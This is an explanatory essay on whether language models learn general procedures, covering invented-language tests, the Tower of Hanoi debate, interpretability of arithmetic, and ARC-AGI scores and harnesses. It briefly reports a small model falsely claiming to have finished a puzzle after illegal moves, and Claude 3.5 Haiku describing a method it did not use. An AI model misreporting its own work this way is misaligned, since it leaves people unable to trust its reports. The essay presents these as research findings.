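*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models can follow the rules of languages invented for the experiment. The title refers to the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. The researchers described each language in English without showing any sample output, and collected 50 responses per rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode, OLMo 2, and a version of Llama 3 not trained to follow instructions.

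In one test, the experimenters listed the same pairs of letters, all rare in English, in two prompts. The first prompt was for an ordinary English story. The second was for a story in a new language, with the pairs described as parts of its words. A model that only repeated its prompt would use the pairs equally often in both stories. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs with the first prompt and 56.6% with the second. Llama 3 was the only model tested that showed no reliable difference.

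The translation tests were more demanding. In one, models had to translate between two invented languages that used the same word endings for different tenses. For example, "-qw" marked the past in one language and the future in the other, so copying it would change the meaning. There were about fifteen such rules. All the models' translations were closer to the correct one than random strings were, and Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly.

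Another version replaced words with numbers and punctuation marks, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Qwen3 did far worse with its reasoning mode off.

This is good evidence against the claim in the title. The experimenters searched eight large training collections for 19 telltale strings and found only one, in unrelated text, so the models had probably not seen these languages. But doing better than random strings is an easy standard to meet, and Zimmerman and colleagues aimed only to show that models follow some rules beyond surface patterns. The steep drop in the last test also has several possible causes, since that version had about two more rules and gave spaces and punctuation new meanings. The models are old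 for 2026, and reasoning helped Qwen3 a lot, which suggests that newer models would do better.

### Longer problems and the Tower of Hanoi

Another way to look for a general procedure is to keep the rules the same and make the problem longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves every case: move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves M(n) therefore satisfies

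M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

That is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero between about seven and nine disks. Around that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were well within their output limits. Putting the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

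A long solution is easy to spoil. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

If a model has a 0.999 probability of getting each move in the Tower of Hanoi right, independently of the other moves, its chance of completing the shortest solution without error is 97% for five disks, 77% for eight and 36% for ten. Falling accuracy is therefore compatible with a model that has the right procedure and occasionally makes a mistake in applying it.

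However, a constant error rate doesn't fit the results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that made one mistake every 40 moves would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude almost always solved it. The first 31 moves with eight disks move the top five, so the models often got through the part they could do reliably and failed soon afterwards. They didn't fail after a fixed number of moves either, since Claude made about 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

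### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics soon objected that the experiment had instead measured the models' limits on output length. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), drafted largely by Claude Opus, is the best-known reply. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 15 disks needs some 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

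Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping all puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the objection doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have left. But a model that stopped for that reason would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early in the lists.

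Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing puzzle was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for not finding one. They removed these cases too. They point out that most models failed with just three pairs, a case that can be solved in eleven moves, and suggest that larger examples are rare on the web.

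Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models know the algorithm, but they may have recalled the program, which appears in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they were testing whether models can carry out the steps themselves. The two sides are partly arguing about different abilities. Whether a model can list all 32,767 moves matters to someone who wants it to follow a long written procedure unaided, but not to a buyer who can run the program.

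### Later attempts at the same puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 replication with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution in stages, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. However, it solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Puzzles of that size need a boat that holds at least four people, which makes them easy because one pair can stay with the boat and take the others across one pair at a time.

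*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let models make one move at a time and see the resulting position, so they no longer had to keep track of the disks. The collapse still came at least as early. Some models lose track of the puzzle entirely. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, placed a disk on a smaller one at move 23 of 127, kept making illegal moves, and then said it had finished.

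Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used another approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) and solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call to a small OpenAI model for each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, but no earlier moves. The system sampled several answers and accepted one once it led by enough votes.

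The model did not have to discover the rule, so this result is not evidence that it could. But it does show that a language model can apply a rule a million times without error if the harness gives it a fresh start at each step. The earlier failures therefore had a lot to do with working through a long record of previous steps.

### Why a shortcut can fit all the training data

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why such a record can cause trouble. It compares two ways of solving a problem made up of smaller ones. With ordinary chain of thought, a model writes all its working in one long text and can read all of it at each step. A recursive model starts a new text for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes back only the answer.

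An example is the expression add(square(double(2)), 1), where each step keeps only the last digit of its result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. When the recursive model squares 4, its input is only "square 4", while the chain-of-thought model's input also includes everything written before that.

The theory assumes a learner that picks the shortest rule fitting all its training examples. Let L be the length of that rule in bits and n the number of examples, drawn independently from one source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

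error on new examples from the same source ≤ [L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / n.

A 1,000-bit rule learned from 100,000 examples has an error rate of at most 0.7%, with 99% confidence. A chain-of-thought model, which reads the whole text, can imitate the recursive model with a rule only a constant factor longer, so reading the whole text raises this bound only a little. But the bound applies only to examples from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut works as well as the intended rule.

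Suppose a learner has to recognise strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s, and trains on every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only these two strings fits the training data perfectly and may be shorter than one that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

Yang and colleagues prove a related result about subproblems. Suppose the learner finds a rule that reads the whole text and is shorter than any rule that fits the same data by reading only the current subproblem. Then the learner gets at least one subproblem in the training data right in its original place but wrong when it appears alone. If the rule got all these subproblems right alone, it would itself fit the data by reading only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than any rule that does so.

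They tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on such expressions. The working in the training examples was at most 595 tokens long.

| Length of working, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

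The two models would have ranked equal on a test drawn from the training range. When the working was 2 to 2.5 times as long as the training limit, one model was still nearly perfect, while the other's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit.

To check that shortcuts could cause such failures, the experimenters planted some. In one case, an intermediate value in the working always equalled the final answer during training. The chain-of-thought model and the recursive model both scored 100% on familiar problems. When the two values no longer matched, the chain-of-thought model got 7.0% right, and 92.7% of its answers were the planted value. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, got 87.3% right.

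The theorem establishes when a shortcut must cause a failure, but not how often large language models learn one. Real training doesn't search for the shortest rule, and frontier models learn from far more varied text than these expressions. Recursion also helps only when the subproblems are familiar, which is why the recursive model's score dropped on the longest problems. Still, the result gives a precise reason why we can't tell whether a procedure is general by adding test items from the training source.

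Training on short problems can produce skills that extend to longer ones without any recursion. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on word problems with one to five steps. On problems with 11 to 18 steps, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 rose from 44% to 87%. The 1-billion version rose from 3% to only 27%, although it scored 90% on five-step problems. If its error rate per step had stayed constant, it would have scored around 74% on the longer problems, so here too each step became less reliable as problems got longer. Supervised fine-tuning carried over less well, and on two other kinds of problem it sometimes left models worse than before.

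Giving a network somewhere to store its working can also help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained state space models, an alternative to the transformer, to use an external memory. The models could then evaluate logical networks with 1,000 nodes, far larger than those in their training examples, but they generalised much less far on the Tower of Hanoi.

### A network that adds on a clock

Failure on longer problems can expose a shortcut, but success doesn't reveal which method the model used. Researchers can sometimes work out a small network's method by examining the network itself, as Neel Nanda and colleagues did in 2023 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their transformer added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after dividing by 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock.

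There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on about 30% of them. It first memorised these while failing on the rest. After much more training, it got almost all the others right too.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turned each number a into the waves cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few values of k. It then combined the waves for the two numbers using school trigonometry, such as

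cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y.

Each possible answer c received a score that was roughly the sum, over those values of k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term is 1 when c is the right answer. A single slow wave would hardly distinguish it from its neighbours, because an answer that is off by one still gets 0.998 with k = 1, compared with −0.65 with k = 41. Adding several waves therefore makes the right answer stand out.

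Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by intervening in the network. Removing the few frequencies it used ruined its performance, while removing the others did not. This is about as clear a case of a general procedure as anyone has found inside a trained network, but the procedure is general only for this task. The network can't accept the number 113 or switch to a clock with 114 hours without more training.

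### How language models add

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for a comparable algorithm in language models, including versions of Llama 3. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), they report that the models instead used many partial rules at once. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and each made answers that fitted its pattern more likely. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour answers between 150 and 180 and another might favour answers ending in 8, so both would support the correct answer, 158. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem lowered accuracy on it far more than switching off other neurons.

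Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from 2025, describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's own explanation is therefore weak evidence about which procedure it used.

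A partial rule can still be general. The rule for last digits holds for numbers of any length, and Anthropic found the same component active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a journal reference whose year depended on the volume number. Enough such rules can cover every two-digit sum, and the model then gives the same answers to those sums as the column method would.

Longer numbers should show whether a model has learned a general procedure for arithmetic, because an answer's rough size and last digit don't determine the digits in between. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy falls quickly as numbers get longer, especially in multiplication, and that models have particular trouble with the middle digits. But in one study it cites, models were better at finding the first digit of an answer than the last, although the last is easier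 to calculate.

These findings concern what a model does when it answers immediately. A reasoning model can instead write out the columns one at a time and use its partial rules only for single digits. People do much the same when they recall that 6 + 9 = 15 and apply a general method to the columns. So finding partial rules inside one step doesn't show that the model's written working lacks a general procedure.

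### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, from 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts well must have learned the underlying law. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. In Newton's theory, one law determines all these orbits: the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

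F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where G is a constant.

The experimenters then trained the model a little further to predict forces and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. If the model had been using Newton's law, this small amount of training should have been enough to reveal it. The formulas they found were not Newton's, and they differed depending on which solar systems they used. The model seemed to have learned separate rules that worked for particular cases.

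The model's near-perfect predictions of position carried over badly to a closely related question about force, so its skill was shallow with respect to that change. It may still have learned a general description of orbits that doesn't involve force, since Kepler described the planets' elliptical motion decades before Newton explained it. Brief extra training also shows only what a model extends to easily, so the model may have learned more than this test revealed.

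### What inspection can settle at frontier scale

Inspection is most convincing when researchers intervene. If they switch off a component and the answer changes as predicted, they have good evidence that the component helped produce the answer. Such experiments can rule out a specific claim, such as that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries digits when it adds two small numbers without writing out the steps, but the model may still use another method on other problems.

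Nanda's network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can check them all, which is impossible for a model that accepts any text. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and even in those cases captured only part of the computation. Understanding one short prompt could take them hours, while a frontier model may write many thousands of tokens in answer to a single question. Outsiders can't examine the weights of most leading models.

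For frontier models, the evidence for or against a general procedure still comes mainly from how they behave when rules change and problems get longer. Inspecting a model's internals can improve these tests by suggesting which problems to use. For example, if a model estimates the size of a sum separately from its last digit, testers can write sums with long chains of carries, where a rough estimate and a correct last digit are not enough to get the answer.

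## Whether models can handle environments they have never seen

In a novelty test, solvers have to work out the rules themselves, whereas a model given a base-9 addition problem is told the new rule. The best-known novelty tests are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation. Language models scored 0% on the first in 2020 and under 1% on the third in March 2026. The best now score above 90% on all three, at least with a suitable harness. It is harder to say how much of that rise came from the models and how much came from the way people tested and trained them.

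### A grid puzzle

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, together with the definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented example:

```
Example 1                     Example 2
input         output          input         output
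3 3 3 0 0     3 3 3 0 0       0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
3 0 3 0 0     3 6 3 0 0       0 3 3 3 3     0 3 3 3 3
3 3 3 0 3     3 3 3 0 3       0 3 0 0 3     0 3 6 6 3
0 0 0 0 3     0 0 0 0 3       0 3 3 3 3     0 3 3 3 3

Test input
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 0 3 0 0
0 3 0 3 3 3
0 3 3 3 0 3
0 0 0 3 3 3
```

The rule is to put a 6 in every space that the 3s completely enclose. In the third row of Example 1, a 0 between two 3s doesn't change, so a solver who first guessed that every such 0 becomes a 6 would be wrong. In the test grid, only the 0 inside the ring at the lower right becomes a 6. The slot to its left stays empty because it is open at the top.

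People see the digits as colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, while language models get the digits themselves. Real grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles doesn't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and its puzzles often combine several rules.

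### Public, semi-private and private sets

The foundation publishes some of its puzzles, so anyone can study them or train a model on them, and keeps two other sets back. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the foundation tested OpenAI's o3 model on 400 public and 100 semi-private puzzles. The foundation reserves the private set for its yearly competition, in which the entries run without internet access.

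The 2020 competition winner solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures for language models, which were 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included the public training puzzles in o3's training data.

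Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in a similar way, but faster. The best competition entry of 2025 got 24% on the private set, and ARC Prize (2025) scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% that December. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the competition results of 4 December 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen's system at 91.25%.

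Some systems solve a fair share of these puzzles without being good at much else. In the same results, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles with a program that contains no neural network and needs 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. A moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of general ability, even when the puzzles are new.

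### Whether training had absorbed the puzzles

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that training had made the first two benchmarks familiar to leading models. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain which digit stood for which colour, but the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

Both colours are right. Someone assigning the ten ARC colours to the digits at random would get both right about one time in ninety. The usual codes for coloured text on a computer terminal don't explain the match either, because they make 3 yellow and 6 cyan. So Gemini 3 had almost certainly trained on material about ARC puzzles.

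This does not establish the foundation's full claim, which is that the private puzzles resembled the public ones so closely that training on artificial puzzles had covered them too. ARC puzzles and their colours are all over the internet, so a model can know the colour code without having practised enough to find the private puzzles easy. The winners of the 2025 competition openly trained on artificial puzzles, so the method works to some extent, but how much it raised the scores of Gemini 3 or other leading models is unknown. Measuring that would require a copy of the model trained without any such puzzles.

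### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The original prompt included only a statement that the model was playing a game, an instruction to try to win, and directions for sending moves.

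In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects and the goal, which is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on ideas people are thought to have from early childhood, for example that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

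ARC-AGI-3 also makes a smaller share of its tasks public. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for each private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games are easier than the hidden ones and share few mechanics with them, so practice on the public games should help less than practice on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles.

### Checking that two games are different

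The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. They tested the second requirement by comparing the lengths of programs. Suppose that a program of length a solves one game and a program of length b solves another. If a single program solves both and its length c satisfies

c ≤ (a + b) / 2,

the two games are probably too similar. With solutions of 400 and 600 lines, a joint program of 500 lines or fewer would count against the pair.

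The idea comes from the same theory as Chollet's definition, in which two things share information if a short program can produce both. But the threshold is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so if a and b are the shortest possible lengths, c can't be less than either of them, or less than their average. The check would then flag a pair only if a single program solved both games and was no longer than the shortest program for either. Real programs are longer than they need to be, so in practice the check can also flag pairs that are less alike, but two games can share a good deal and still pass.

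The check also compares the games only with each other. The paper describes a design rule about similarity to existing games but no measurement of it. Outsiders can't rule out that a model has trained on something close to a particular game.

### What people can do

To find out whether people could solve the games, the foundation paid members of the public $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

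At least two people solved each game, so the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of them. This doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI later used the foundation's records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because the benchmark is supposed to measure how quickly someone learns an unfamiliar game. For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it by their number of actions and take the median as the human baseline (the slower of the middle two if the number of people is even). Then

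efficiency = human baseline / agent's actions, capped at 1.15

level score = efficiency².

If the baseline is 20 actions and an agent takes 40, its efficiency is 0.5 and its level score is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. Squaring penalises slow play, so an agent can't score well by trying everything. The foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a typical human, so a completed level is worth at least about 0.04.

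Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, and a player has to complete each level to reach the next. Suppose the agent needs twice the human number of actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 0.10.

An agent that matched people on those three levels would score 0.40. A separate cap prevents it from scoring higher by playing them even faster. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so a score of 10% doesn't mean the agent finished one game in ten.

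Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, not how much computation it uses. The count starts at the first move, so it excludes everything the model learned in training.

### The scores from March to December

The foundation's official leaderboard leaves out results on the public games. The table shows the leaderboard scores for some leading models in 2026. Under the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only what it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter lets it use its developer's own system for keeping track of a long session.

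| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal's account of the foundation's announcement. The competition for systems that run offline had a separate ranking, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

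With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won. It now finds leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people.

Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

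### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. Language models read the logs first, and people checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but couldn't infer from this how the game worked. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy the pattern.

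The models also misidentified the games as well-known ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. This resembles the bias towards probable text that McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers, since in both cases the model defaults to something common in its training data.

Winning a level didn't always help with the next one. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character, but the first level could be won despite this error, and the model completed it in 37 actions. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

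The recordings show the model and its harness together, so the harness may have caused some of these failures, even though they look like a lack of the skill the benchmark is meant to test. For example, a model may have dropped a good idea because the idea was no longer in its input.

### What the harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model could beat Pokémon FireRed and had completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

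The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, at about one character per cell, so the history could hold at most about 42 pictures. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so a model playing as well as a person would no longer have the start of that level in its history by the time it reached the end.

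OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The model was the same, so at least on these games, its score under the official harness had greatly understated what it could do.

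The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored on the official leaderboard, where the games are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol had previously scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the same harness. If the two settings also tripled its semi-private score, it would get about 23%, which is below Opus 5's score.

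### Which kinds of help should count

The foundation had chosen a plain harness because it wanted every model to face the same conditions and thinks a truly general system shouldn't need special help. In a reply that The Decoder quotes, Chollet accepted general settings if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. Harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3, or containing knowledge of its format, remain excluded. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less fair, but found this acceptable if the foundation reports the settings and costs.

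ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both harnesses, and the foundation now publishes results for each. Astra's score depends more on the harness than on reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum.

Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off reasons more in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

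The Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, because human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The Standard harness differs slightly in that it measures whether a model can decide what it will need later and write it down. That skill is useful, and Fable 5.2 evidently has more of it than Gemini 4 Argon, but a model that lacks it may still be good at learning new games.

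### Harnesses built for the public games

Other developers went much further than changing two settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema. It makes the model treat a game as a physicist might treat an experiment:

1. The model decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter.
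2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. The harness compares the program's predictions with everything that has happened so far, and the model corrects the program.
4. The model plans its moves inside the program before trying them in the game.

With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 98.98% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the official leaderboard. Schema doesn't change a model's weights, so these models must have been able to do each step once Schema organised the work.

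The size of the gap is misleading, though. The public games are easier, and anyone building a harness can study them. Zeng and colleagues also replayed every game with a score below 80, using Fable 5 in one case and a higher reasoning setting in the other, and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two results raises the average even without a stronger model. If every run of a game has an equal chance of scoring 60 or 100, single runs average 80, but replaying each 60 and keeping the better score raises the average to 90. This effect can't produce 99% by itself, but the combined score doesn't show how well Opus 4.8 would have done alone.

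ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other systems with reported scores of 99% or 100% on the public set. To show how little such a score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

A harness that works on some games may fail on others. In one of the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had developed the harness on three public games and had not seen the others.

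It can be hard to tell whether a harness is general. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, on the forum Hacker News, lairv relayed the view of one harness's makers that it was not specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts. Results on hidden games would settle this better than reading prompts, since a harness that helps only with familiar games should raise the score on hidden ones very little.

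### Why the scores rose

The rise could reflect better models, set-ups that let models show more of their ability, or training on similar games. How to interpret the scores below 1% depends on which of these explains the rise.

If the models improved, the early scores were roughly right, and the March models really were poor at learning new games. The best evidence of improvement is that scores under the Standard harness alone rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. ARC Prize did change its prompt in June to encourage models to carry useful notes forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. But the jump from Opus 4.8's 1.5% to Opus 5's 30.2% came after the change.

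Later models also play differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers had not seen a model do before. Astra kept compact notes of the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Habits like these would help in many unfamiliar situations and make a model less dependent on a harness that remembers things for it.

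The scores probably exaggerate how sudden the improvement was. Suppose that an agent has the same chance p of solving each of a game's five levels, plays as efficiently as a person when it succeeds, and has to stop when it fails. Its expected score is

(p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵) / 15.

The score is 2% if p is 0.2, 12% if p is 0.5, and 69% if p is 0.9. A model's score therefore rises more than thirtyfold when it goes from solving one level in five to solving nine in ten. The early scores correctly showed that the models were a long way from finishing these games, but a score near zero doesn't mean that they had none of the relevant skill.

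If better set-ups explain the rise, the early scores understated the models' ability. This is clearly true to some extent. Two general settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, and the Provider Adapter raised Gemini 4 Argon's from 49.8% to 97.5%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had called the 7.8% score "scandalous" in July, before OpenAI showed how much of the problem was due to the harness.

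It is less certain how far this applies to the March models. Some of the early failures happened because the model never formed the right idea, and better memory can't fix that. When a model mistook a game for Breakout, for example, a longer history might only have reinforced the mistake. The foundation could test this by running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with the reasoning preserved. My guess is that their scores would clearly improve but stay well below Astra's.

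If developers trained their models on similar games, the early scores were a fair measure of how well models handle unfamiliar environments, and the later scores are too high. The foundation expected such training and warned of systems trained on large numbers of artificial games resembling those in the benchmark. Anyone can learn the format from the 25 public games, and developers were already paying for many kinds of training environments. But the foundation has published no evidence like the Gemini 3 colour code for ARC-AGI-3, and its report on Astra describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation.

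Developers can prepare a system for these games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry based on an open Qwen model, running offline on a single graphics card. The agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. One chosen entry also switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning on earlier sessions. The best entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many small improvements rather than any single component, so it is unclear from the score how much the extra training contributed.

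The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on lookalikes could explain Astra's results only if it transferred well to unfamiliar mechanics. But such practice could teach a model features the games share, such as that the first level is a tutorial, every key is worth trying once, and the goal is often to match a pattern. A person who had played a hundred such games would have the same advantage over the foundation's testers, who were new to them.

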